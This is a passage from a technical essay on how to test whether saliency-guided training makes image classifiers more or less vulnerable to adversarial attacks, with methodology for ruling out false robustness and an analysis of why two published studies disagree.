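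One can also check the direction of a saliency-guided model's gradients by eye, as Ganz and colleagues did for their own models. To do this, one runs PGD towards a chosen wrong class, with a budget far too large for a normal attack, and looks at the resulting image. If the model has perceptually aligned gradients, the image starts to look like the chosen class. If static appears on top of the object instead, the model's saliency maps have become sparse without its gradients gaining the perceptual alignment that came with robustness in those experiments.

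## Attacking the models and ruling out false robustness

Gradients and saliency maps can only help predict how easily a model is fooled, so the comparison requires attacking all three models. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but a failed attack may just have been weak. A weak attack could therefore make either the saliency-guided model or the standard model falsely appear to be the more robust of the two.

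### The order of the tests

The first step is to fix the norm and a grid of budgets, so that nobody can later pick the budget with the most striking result. None of the three models has had adversarial training, so the grid needs very small values. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Noack and colleagues kept only 0.74% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. At the usual 8/255, all three models would probably score near zero, which would hide any difference between them. For CIFAR-10, budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 are more informative. For MNIST, the grid could run from 0.05 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05. Both grids should also include 0.5. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out in its checklist that an attacker with this budget can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

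The next step is to measure clean accuracy on the full test set and run PGD on the same images. A hundred steps from each of ten random starting points is a reasonable first setting. If doubling the number of steps fools more images, the attack had not converged. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) use a finer test, counting an attack as unfinished if its last ten steps still account for at least 1% of its total progress on the loss. They also found that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries returned the last image of each run, even when an earlier one had already fooled the model, so saving the best image from every run is safer.

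After PGD comes AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on the class scores aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
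- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components, nearly all built to resist attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is especially important on MNIST, where it was the strongest of the four on eight of nine models and tied for strongest on the other. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Since 2021, the code has automatically checked for models on which the standard version may not be enough, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

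Finally, the full evaluation should be repeated for each training seed, because robust accuracy can vary widely between seeds. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, two variants at one budget had average robust accuracies of 59% and 54% over ten seeds, with standard deviations of 14.5 and 12.6 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that five-point difference is about six points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

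With five seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side. An interval based only on the number of test images leaves out the variation between training runs and is often narrower. For 10,000 images and an accuracy of 41%, it extends about one percentage point either side.

### Why saliency-guided models need extra care

Obfuscated gradients mislead an attack, making a model look robust when it isn't. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model isn't differentiable or the arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients vary because classification involves random steps. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term for defences whose design causes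 the problem, but here it also covers networks that develop such gradients during training. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Saliency-guided training has none of the obvious causes. It changes only the training, and the finished network is as differentiable as an ordinary one. The risk is numerical. Ismail and colleagues show that after saliency-guided training most pixels have output gradients around zero, while a few have very large ones. The cross-entropy loss can then shrink all of these further, because its gradient is

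$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $y$ is the true class. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero, so the whole sum shrinks.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits. Each pixel's gradient is a sum of many positive and negative contributions, and if they nearly cancel, the rounding error can exceed the result. The sign of the gradient is then noise, but FGSM and PGD still move the pixel as far as any other. One wrong sign barely weakens the attack, because a pixel with a tiny gradient has little effect on the loss. The attack weakens more if hundreds of pixels have wrong signs, or if their gradients grow a short distance away from the original image.

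If a classifier is confident enough, its whole loss gradient rounds to zero. Suppose we multiply the weights and the constant of the four-pixel classifier by 1,000 instead of ten, which again leaves its ℓ∞ distance to the boundary at 0.083. The score is now 500, and the probability of class B, about $e^{-500}$, is too small for a 32-bit number. The computer stores it as zero, so the gradient is zero at every pixel and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The classifier then looks robust at a budget of 0.1, even though that is enough to cross the boundary. PGD's random start rarely helps, because the gradient is also zero at most of the possible starting points.

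This happens in ordinary networks too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports experiments on undefended networks that detect filled-in bubbles on scanned ballots. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one ResNet-20's robust accuracy was 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, although a larger budget can only help an attacker. With a loss based on the scores, its robust accuracy was 0% at both budgets.

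Like MNIST images, the ballot images are small and easy enough to classify that a network can become extremely confident. The standard model could therefore look falsely robust, which would make the saliency-guided model seem more vulnerable than it is. Recording the share of test images with a loss gradient of exactly zero and the median gap between the two highest scores for every model would check for this.

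### Warning signs

The table lists the five signs from Athalye and colleagues, plus a test that Croce and Hein used.

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One step fools more images than many steps | The longer attack gets stuck | Other step sizes, more random starts |
| Transferred or gradient-free attacks beat white-box ones | Harmful perturbations exist, but the gradients don't lead to them | A different loss, more gradient-free queries |
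| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attack is failing, since it could swap in an image of another class | Repair the attack before using its other results |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | The attack can't use the extra room | A different loss or step size |
| Random search finds perturbations that PGD missed | PGD is searching in the wrong places | More random starts, a gradient-free attack |
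| Accuracy changes with a margin loss or rescaled scores | Confidence has flattened the cross-entropy loss | Keep the margin loss |

The margin loss is $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, the highest wrong score minus the true class's score. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it contains no probabilities, so it doesn't flatten when the model is confident. Another simple test is to divide all the scores by 100, which doesn't change any of the model's answers and so shouldn't change its accuracy under attack. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested had an accuracy of 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 41.2% with their score-based loss. That loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling doesn't affect it. With two classes there is no third score, so the ballot researchers used the margin alone.

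A warning sign can suggest that a defence's robustness is overestimated, but not by how much. Athalye and colleagues examined a defence that combined adversarial training with a special encoding of the pixels. Its accuracy was 80% under its inventors' white-box attack. The warning sign was a lower accuracy, 67%, on images perturbed to fool a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 30%.

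For transferred attacks, a separate standard network with its own seed can supply the perturbed images for all three models. That network should misclassify these images with high confidence. Pintor and colleagues caution that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which makes it unsuitable here. It is better to use PGD and keep the image with the highest loss.

Passing all these tests doesn't prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case. A model may also be partly robust and partly obfuscated. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests this reading when accuracy is high under white-box attacks but only fair under black-box ones.

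Two further checks test the attack itself. The method in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) turns the classifier into a two-class one for which a harmful perturbation is certain to exist. An attack that can't find it is too weak to trust. A cheaper check is to nudge the image a distance $\eta$ in a random direction $v$ and then in the opposite direction. The measured slope,

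$$\frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta},$$

should match the slope that the gradient predicts, $v^\top \nabla_x L$. The evaluation of a defence called *DRIFT* (2025) used ten directions per image and three values of $\eta$. For a very confident model, it would be sensible to do this in 64-bit arithmetic, because rounding could otherwise swamp the difference.

### Few-pixel attacks

Saliency-guided training is most likely to do harm by helping an attacker who is allowed to change only a few pixels, and the ℓ∞ tests can miss this.

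The best-known attack of this kind is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues (2016), which Ross and Doshi-Velez also used. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), JSMA starts from a chosen wrong class and computes the gradient of every class score with respect to every pixel. It then rates each pixel by how much changing it would raise the chosen class's score relative to the others. It changes the highest-rated pixel, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the model gives the wrong answer or the attack reaches its limit. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) reports that in the original experiments JSMA succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the input features, which would be about 32 pixels in an MNIST-sized image.

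*Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes versions of JSMA that use scores and others that use probabilities. The score version is preferable here because the probabilities can flatten when the model is confident. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) adds a version that succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

JSMA could bias this comparison because it uses gradients to choose which pixels to change. If the saliency-guided model has less noisy gradients, JSMA may find its weak pixels faster even if the standard model has equally weak ones. The result would then reflect the quality of the saliency map rather than the vulnerability of the model.

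A newer attack searches more thoroughly. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, minimise a margin loss together with a smooth count of the altered values:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum is close to the number of large changes but still has a usable gradient. At every step, σ-zero resets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the model and lowers it otherwise, and it keeps the successful image with the fewest changes. It also rescales each gradient so that the largest entry is 1, which prevents problems from gradients that are small but not zero. Cinà and colleagues report that it found smaller perturbations than competing attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

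σ-zero counts colour values, not pixels, so ten changes to a CIFAR-10 image could affect ten pixels or as few as four. It also still uses gradients, so a few-pixel attack based on random search, such as Sparse-RS, is a useful companion.

If saliency-guided training makes a model more vulnerable by concentrating its sensitivity, the median number of changes needed to fool it should fall. If the training only removes sensitivity from the background, the median should stay about the same, because a few-pixel attack rarely needs to alter background pixels. An increase would be evidence that the high-gradient pixels themselves had become harder to exploit.

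### Attacks on part of the image

Attacks confined to selected pixels test more directly where the vulnerability lies. An evaluator ranks the pixels of each test image by the gradient of the gap between the two highest scores, then runs the attacks twice, changing only the top half of the pixels in one run and only the bottom half in the other. For PGD, both the random start and every update are set to zero outside the chosen half.

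In the earlier 4-by-4 example, with a budget of 0.1, an attack on the high half lowers the score from 1.0 to −0.1 and changes the answer. An attack on the low half lowers it only to 0.86.

The high-gradient half of the pixels may differ between models, so it helps to run the test twice, once with each model's own ranking and once with the standard model's ranking for all three. An attack on the full image can use any perturbation that an attack confined to half the pixels can. If a confined attack fools a model on an image where the full attack failed, the full attack needs fixing.

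If Karkehabadi's explanation is right, attacks on the high-gradient half should damage the saliency-guided model more than the other two. If Guesmi and colleagues are right that the training suppresses irrelevant features, it should help mainly in the low-gradient half. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) also gives a reason to expect a benefit, because a model that relies on fewer pixels leaves the attacker fewer options. The remaining options may not be weaker, however, and attacks on the high-gradient half can test whether they are.

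False robustness could also appear in the low half. If PGD fails there but a gradient-free attack limited to the same pixels succeeds, the model still responds to the background, even though its gradients don't show it.

### Reading the results

The following results are invented. All rows except the last show percentages for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The last row gives the median number of colour values that σ-zero had to change. The last three columns give three possible outcomes for the saliency-guided model, with the same standard and randomly masked models in each case. The ± figures are 95% intervals over five seeds.

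| Invented results | Standard | Randomly masked | Saliency-guided, case A | Saliency-guided, case B | Saliency-guided, case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 44 | 45 | 33 | 58 | 71 |
| All ℓ∞ attacks combined | 41 ± 2 | 42 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | 55 ± 2 | 43 ± 4 |
| High-gradient half only | 50 | 51 | 32 | 57 | 52 |
| Low-gradient half only | 86 | 87 | 91 | 91 | 87 |
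| Values changed by σ-zero | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

Case A supports "more vulnerable". The saliency-guided model is 11 points below the standard one (interval roughly 9 to 13) and 12 points below the randomly masked one. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because the attacks overturn 68% of the answers that the saliency-guided model had right, compared with 56% for the standard model. The low-gradient half became safer and the high-gradient half much less safe, as Karkehabadi's explanation predicts. The few-pixel result also supports "more vulnerable".

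Case B supports calling the model less vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, because its advantage holds under all the attacks and random masking does not reproduce it. Both halves improved, so a quieter background can't be the whole explanation. If σ-zero had needed only five changes instead of nine, the model would have been harder to fool with an ℓ∞ attack but easier to fool by changing a few pixels.

In case C, we cannot tell whether the model is more robust than the standard one. PGD alone suggests an advantage of 27 points, but the other attacks reduce it to 2, with an interval from about −2 to 6. The large disagreement between the attacks also suggests obfuscated gradients, so a better attack might reduce the 43% accuracy further.

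The same reasoning gives a decision table for real results:

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The saliency-guided model is clearly below both controls, and the controls show no warning signs | More vulnerable, for this norm and budget |
| The saliency-guided model is clearly above both controls and shows no warning signs | Less vulnerable, for this norm and budget |
| The saliency-guided and randomly masked models are about equal, and both differ from the standard one | The training changes robustness, but the choice of pixels probably isn't the reason |
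| ℓ∞ and few-pixel attacks give opposite results | The answer depends on the attacker |
| The difference disappears under another loss or a gradient-free attack | Cannot tell until a stronger attack has been tried |
| The interval for the difference includes zero | Cannot tell without more seeds |

We can conclude that the saliency-guided model is more vulnerable only if the controls show no warning signs that their accuracy under attack is overstated. To conclude that it is less vulnerable, we need the saliency-guided model itself to be free of those signs.

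## The published comparisons and why they disagree

### Karkehabadi's experiment

Karkehabadi stayed close to the original method. His MNIST classifier has the same layers as that of Ismail and colleagues: two convolutional layers with filters three pixels wide, two fully connected layers, and dropout at rates of 0.25 and 0.5. For CIFAR-10, he used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. He trained all the networks for 100 epochs in batches of 256 images, using Adadelta, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.1. Saliency-guided training masked 50% of the pixels.

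Clean accuracy was slightly lower with saliency-guided training than with standard training. It fell from 99.3% to 98.8% on MNIST and from 82.8% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10. But the 82.8% with standard training is about nine points lower than Ismail and colleagues reached with a ResNet-18, so some part of the training must have differed from theirs.

He then attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and BIM from Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, and found that the saliency-guided ones did worse. He reports this only as curves of test accuracy against perturbation size, with no robust accuracies in the text, so readers have to estimate the size of the loss from the plots. PGD is BIM with a random start, so the three attacks provide less independent evidence than three unrelated attacks would.

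*On the Connection Between Saliency Guided Training and Robustness in Image Classification*, from a 2024 conference, appears to be a later version of this study with three more authors. Guesmi and colleagues cite it as the earlier finding that their results contradict. The 2024 version may report settings and numbers that the 2023 paper leaves out.

### The experiment of Guesmi and colleagues

Guesmi and colleagues used AlexNet, a larger convolutional network originally built for photographs, on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used MIFGSM, an iterative attack that adds momentum, so that each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. Their text gives these results:

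| Dataset and attack | Budget | Standard | Saliency-guided | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.25 | 27.88% | 51.79% (k = 30%) | 23.9 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.25 | 27.88% | 44.29% (k = 50%) | 16.4 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.2 | 16.36% | 49.08% (k = 30%) | 32.7 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.25 | not given | not given | about 20 |
| MNIST, MIFGSM | 0.25 | not given | not given | about 30 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.025 | not given | not given | more than 20 |

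They also report similar gains under the other attacks on CIFAR-10. These gains are large for a method that trains the network without perturbed images.

On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.2 did much more damage to the standard network than FGSM with a larger budget of 0.25. Against the saliency-guided network with k = 30%, the two attacks did nearly the same damage, leaving accuracies of 49.08% under PGD and 51.79% under FGSM. Saliency-guided training may have made the loss closer to linear, so that a single step is already near the worst case and the network is more robust. Alternatively, PGD may have got stuck, in which case the worst-case accuracy is below 49.08%. Plotting the loss after each PGD step and running an attack that doesn't use gradients could help distinguish these explanations.

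The gain on CIFAR-10 is also surprising given the attack budget of 0.025, or about 6.4/255. Noack and colleagues' results show that a standard CIFAR-10 network has almost no accuracy left at such budgets, and gaining some usually lowers clean accuracy by several points. If saliency-guided training gains 20 points under PGD at this budget, it loses remarkably little clean accuracy for that gain, but we can't tell how much because Guesmi and colleagues don't state clean accuracies.

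### The two sets of choices

The table lists the settings that could affect the comparison. "Not stated" in Karkehabadi's column refers to the 2023 paper.

| | Karkehabadi | Guesmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | AlexNet |
| CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Pretraining | ImageNet, for CIFAR-10 | Not stated |
| Optimiser | Adadelta | SGD |
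| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 on MNIST, 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 |
| Epochs | 100 | 20 on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 on MNIST, 256 on CIFAR-10 |
| Masked fraction k | 50% | 30% and 50% on MNIST, 10% and 20% on CIFAR-10 |
| Sorting rule | Absolute gradient in the text, signed in the pseudocode | Signed in the notation |
| KL penalty | From original to masked output | From masked to original output |
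| Penalty weight λ | Not stated | 1 |
| Clean accuracy, MNIST | 99.3% standard, 98.8% saliency-guided | Not stated |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 82.8% standard, 82.2% saliency-guided | Not stated |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, BIM | FGSM, PGD, MIFGSM |
| Attack steps and step size | Not stated | Not stated |
| Random restarts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Seeds | Not stated | Averages of five "independent tests" |

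Neither the masked fraction nor the network alone can explain the whole disagreement. The two studies got opposite results on MNIST with the same masked fraction (k = 50%), and they disagreed on CIFAR-10 with the same network (a ResNet-18). The optimiser, the learning rate and the order of the KL penalty differ between the studies on both datasets, so any of these could still be the cause. The disagreement could also have a different cause on each dataset.

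The masked fraction may still contribute to the disagreement. In the MNIST results of Guesmi and colleagues, raising k from 30% to 50% lowered the gain by 7.5 points, so masking more pixels may reduce the benefit. On CIFAR-10, Karkehabadi masked at least two and a half times as many pixels as Guesmi and colleagues did. Guesmi and colleagues also say they tuned k and λ, arriving at 10% and 1, but they don't say what they tuned them for. If they chose the values that gave the highest robust accuracy on the test images, their reported gains are somewhat too large.

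### Which pixels did the training mask?

The sorting rule may be the most important of these differences, since sorting gradients by magnitude and sorting them by signed value mask different pixels. Karkehabadi writes that he sorted the gradients by magnitude, although his pseudocode omits the absolute value. Guesmi and colleagues describe sorting the gradients in ascending order and don't mention magnitude, so their code may have masked the pixels with the most negative gradients.

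How much this matters depends on k. If an image's gradients follow a bell curve around zero, the masked pixels account for the following shares of the ℓ1 sum, which determines the first-order damage from an ℓ∞ attack:

| Masked fraction k | Absolute sorting | Signed sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 22% |
| 20% | 3% | 35% |
| 30% | 7% | 44% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |

On CIFAR-10, Guesmi and colleagues masked 10% or 20% of the pixels. With absolute sorting, the masked pixels would contribute at most about 3% of the sum. It's hard to see how training a network to ignore them could raise its accuracy under attack by more than 20 points, unless the penalty also changed how the network responds to the other pixels. With signed sorting, the penalty would act directly on many of the largest gradients, and shrinking those could plausibly make the network harder to fool.

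If Karkehabadi's code sorted gradients by absolute value and Guesmi and colleagues' code did not, the two studies tested different methods and both results could be right. This is a conjecture. Guesmi and colleagues remark that irrelevant features have gradients close to zero, which suggests that they meant to sort by absolute value. Signed sorting also doesn't explain why k = 30% worked better than 50% on MNIST. Checking their code would settle the question, but their paper has a footnote reading "Once paper accepted" in place of a link.

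### How long and how fast the networks trained

On MNIST, Karkehabadi's networks received about 23,500 weight updates, while Guesmi and colleagues' networks received about 9,400. The difference could matter because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that overlong training can damage robustness. If the masking penalty makes a network fit the training images more slowly, a saliency-guided network will be at an earlier stage than a standard one after the same number of epochs. It could then look more robust after 20 epochs but lose that advantage by 100. One could check this by saving both networks every few epochs and attacking each saved copy.

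The learning rate of 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 is reasonable for fine-tuning a pretrained network with SGD, but it is very low for training from random weights, and 100 epochs might then leave both models only partly trained. Guesmi and colleagues don't say whether their network was pretrained. Without a clean accuracy, which would at least show whether training had finished, the CIFAR-10 result is much harder to interpret.

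The two optimisers can also change how strongly the penalty acts. With SGD, a tiny gradient from the penalty produces a tiny change in a weight. Adadelta divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight that receives only tiny gradients can still move about as fast as the others. A likely example in the MNIST networks is the weights in the fully connected layers that respond to the corners of the image. The corners are nearly always black, so the classification loss barely affects these weights, and the penalty may be the main influence on them. The same λ could therefore amount to a stronger penalty in Karkehabadi's experiment, although he doesn't state the λ he used.

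Pretraining could also affect the result because it changes the first pixel rankings. It could improve them or, as experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest, make them worse. Pretraining can't explain the disagreement on MNIST, since Karkehabadi mentions it only for the CIFAR-10 network.

### The order of the KL penalty

Karkehabadi keeps the original penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(\tilde{x}))$, while Guesmi and colleagues swap the two outputs. In the earlier two-class example, where masking lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.5, the swap raises the penalty from 0.64 to 1.61.

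How the penalty changes the network matters more than how large the penalty is. A network can reduce either version of the penalty by becoming more confident on the masked copy or less confident on the original. In this example, the derivative with respect to the original image's score is about 0.045 for Karkehabadi's version and 0.49 for the swapped version, so the swapped version pushes the network about eleven times as hard to be less confident on unmasked images.

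Lower confidence doesn't by itself move the decision boundary further away, but it does help a gradient-based attack work properly. If anything, the swapped penalty should make false robustness less likely in the saliency-guided network, so it seems a weak explanation for the higher accuracy that Guesmi and colleagues measured, though it may have other effects on a deep network. Swapping the order makes almost no difference when masking hardly changes the output, as one would expect with k = 10% and absolute sorting.

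### The attack and its budget

Neither paper reports the number of PGD steps, their size, or the number of random starting points. With too few steps, the result can depend on which network is easier to attack quickly, which could favour the standard network in one study and the saliency-guided network in the other.

In Karkehabadi's MNIST experiment, the standard network may have looked more robust than it was because training for 100 epochs on easy images had made it confident. The masking penalty may keep the saliency-guided network less confident, so that attacks on it work better. The reported robustness ranking of the two networks could then be wrong even if every attack ran without an error. Rerunning the attacks with a margin loss would test this.

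The units of the perturbation budget may also cause confusion. Training code often subtracts the average brightness and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If an attack perturbs a rescaled CIFAR-10 image by 0.025, the actual brightness changes by only about 0.006, or 1.6/255. That would make a 20-point gain under PGD much easier to believe. Guesmi and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the images. Such a mistake would affect both networks equally, so it could explain the size of an effect, but it could explain why the two studies found opposite effects only if saliency-guided training helps at one budget and hurts at another.

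AlexNet adds another ambiguity, because it was designed for images of about 224 by 224 pixels and MNIST images are 28 by 28. Researchers can either shrink the network's first layers or enlarge the images. Enlarging the images to full size turns every original pixel into a block of 64 pixels. If masking comes after enlargement, it replaces individual pixels within these blocks, and the network can recover much of the original picture by averaging. If the attack also comes after enlargement, it has 64 times as many values to change. Guesmi and colleagues don't say which they did.

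They also print the formulas for FGSM and MIFGSM with a minus sign, which is wrong for an attack that uses the true label. But the standard network's accuracy fell sharply under FGSM, so the code evidently used the correct sign.

### Chance

Sampling error from the test set can't explain gains this large. With 10,000 images, a measured accuracy of 27.88% has a standard error of less than half a percentage point. Accuracy could vary much more between training runs, and neither study reports that variation.

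It is unclear whether Guesmi and colleagues' five independent tests involved training each network five times or attacking the same trained networks five times. If they retrained the networks, the 16.4-point gain with k = 50% would lose significance at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of accuracy between runs exceeded about 11 points. For the 32.7-point gain under PGD, it would have to exceed about 22 points. Such values would be high, though the standard deviation for the quantum attention models mentioned above was more than 11 points. If they attacked the same networks, the average gives no information about variation between training runs. Karkehabadi doesn't mention repeated runs, so either of his comparisons could in principle reflect one unusual network.

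### The adversarially trained baseline

Guesmi and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on FGSM images, as a baseline for their own combined method. Its accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.2 was 8.33%, about half that of the standard network. Adversarial training should make a network harder to fool, so something probably went wrong.

A likely cause is catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of training on single-step attacks. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. FGSM shifts each pixel by the full budget except where the brightness range limits the change, so the network can learn to classify fully shifted images correctly while remaining unreliable on smaller shifts in the same direction.

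For example, suppose a network's score for the right class, compared with the wrong one, depends on the size $t$ of the shift in the FGSM direction:

$$s(t) = 1 - 40t + 200t^2.$$

The network classifies the image correctly when $s(t)$ is positive. The score is 1 on the original image and falls at first as $t$ increases, so an attacker following the gradient increases $t$. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM jumps to $t = 0.2$, where the score is 1 again and the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.05 reaches a score of −0.5 after one step and −1 after two, so the network can be fooled well within the budget even though it appears safe under FGSM.

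The risk of this failure grows with the training budget, and budgets on MNIST are large. Guesmi and colleagues plot this network's accuracy under both FGSM and PGD, so a reader can check for the characteristic pattern of high accuracy under FGSM near the training budget and very low accuracy under PGD. The text doesn't state the training budget, so if the pattern is absent, a simpler explanation would be that they trained with a much smaller budget than they used for testing.

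Either way, 49.08% and 8.33% don't show that saliency-guided training protects a network better than adversarial training does. The baseline is weak evidence about adversarial training with PGD, the usual method. The comparison between saliency-guided and standard training doesn't depend on this baseline, so the baseline's failure doesn't directly undermine it. The failure is even slightly reassuring, because it shows that the PGD code could find harmful perturbations for most images on at least one network.

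It also shows why FGSM results need support from a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 gain that Guesmi and colleagues quote for saliency-guided training was measured with FGSM. Catastrophic overfitting can't explain that gain, because saliency-guided training doesn't use FGSM images, but a curved loss could weaken a single-step attack in the same way.

### What follows from each result

Karkehabadi's experiments support the claim that saliency-guided training with k = 50% lowered accuracy under three ℓ∞ attacks for one small network and one pretrained ResNet-18. The successful attacks on the saliency-guided networks are genuine, since each produced an image that the network misclassified. It is unclear whether the standard networks were more robust or the attacks on them were too weak.

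In Guesmi and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, PGD succeeded on most images against the standard MNIST network, which leaves little doubt that this network was easy to fool. But the saliency-guided network's 49.08% is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. To support their conclusion, its accuracy would have to remain well above the standard network's after a stronger attack on both.

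Neither study trained a network with random masking as a control or tried few-pixel attacks. All their attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so if a network's misleading gradients make one attack fail, they may make the others fail too.

Neither paper shows that saliency-guided training made its networks' saliency maps cleaner. Karkehabadi's figures contain accuracy curves and perturbed images, but no saliency maps. Guesmi and colleagues show maps for standard training, adversarial training and their combined method, but not for saliency-guided training alone. Readers therefore have to assume that the method worked as intended, although later experiments on MNIST produced much smaller improvements than the original experiments.

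The most informative replication would use MNIST with k = 50%, where the two studies disagree most directly. It would start by reproducing both results, then swap the networks, sorting rules, KL penalties and training schedules between the studies one at a time, with several seeds for each swap. If swapping the sorting rules reverses the result, for example, the studies disagree because they tested different methods. If replacing the original attack with a stronger one reverses the result, at least one of the published conclusions is wrong.

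### Later work

Later papers cite both experiments, but independent repetitions of either are hard to find. Hong and colleagues cite Guesmi and colleagues and include saliency-guided training as a baseline, but they compare accuracy and explanation quality on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also cites Guesmi and colleagues. The two original comparisons cover only small images, not the text and time-series tasks on which Ismail and colleagues also tested the method.

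Chen and colleagues come closer to the question by attacking networks trained with two methods related to saliency-guided training. They cite saliency-guided training itself and the combined method of Guesmi and colleagues, but test neither. SGDrop hides the most salient features during training, which is roughly the opposite of what saliency-guided training does. DRE encourages a network's explanations to stay consistent across different kinds of data. All the networks are ResNet-50s with ImageNet weights, and the attack is PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.02. The first four datasets contain ordinary photographs, and the others contain wildlife photographs from four camera locations.

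| Dataset | Standard | SGDrop | DRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51% | 70.35% | 77.43% |
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 6.60% | 7.31% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 6.09% | 5.90% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 13.14% | 13.14% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 27.87% | 40.84% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 10.23% | 18.42% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 3.29% | 3.71% |
| Location 100 | 12.13% | 0.52% | 24.01% |

SGDrop did better than standard training on four datasets and worse on the other four. The differences range from a gain of almost 32 points to a loss of almost 12. DRE did better on seven of the eight, though three of those gains were about two points or less. Chen and colleagues don't report how much results vary across seeds, and ten-step PGD is a fairly weak test, so the small differences mean little.

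The large differences are more interesting, because the architecture, training settings and attack were the same throughout. Apparently, a method that changes which pixels a network depends on can help on one dataset and hurt on another. This makes it less surprising that two laboratories using different networks, optimisers and masked fractions got opposite results. Differences between datasets don't fully explain the dispute, since Karkehabadi used the same two datasets as Guesmi and colleagues, but they are a reason not to expect one answer for all classifiers.

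Chen and colleagues also tested their method without adversarial training. This version kept a loss term that pulls the saliency map towards a greyscale copy of the image, and a term that mixes pairs of training images from the same class. On the four camera locations, it raised accuracy under PGD by 0.7 to 26.4 points over standard training. The experiment doesn't separate the two terms, so part of the gain may come from mixing the images.

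Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation*, also report that a method for clearer explanations made networks more robust. They attack mainly the regions that the explanation marks as unimportant and check whether the prediction and the explanation change. They give images that fail this check more weight in the next round of training, but never add the perturbed copies to the training set. Unlike saliency-guided training, which uses random replacement values, this method tests those regions with changes chosen by an attacker. Random values can miss such changes. The result is therefore better evidence for searching unimportant regions for weaknesses than for masking them with noise.

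## Adding robustness to a saliency-guided classifier

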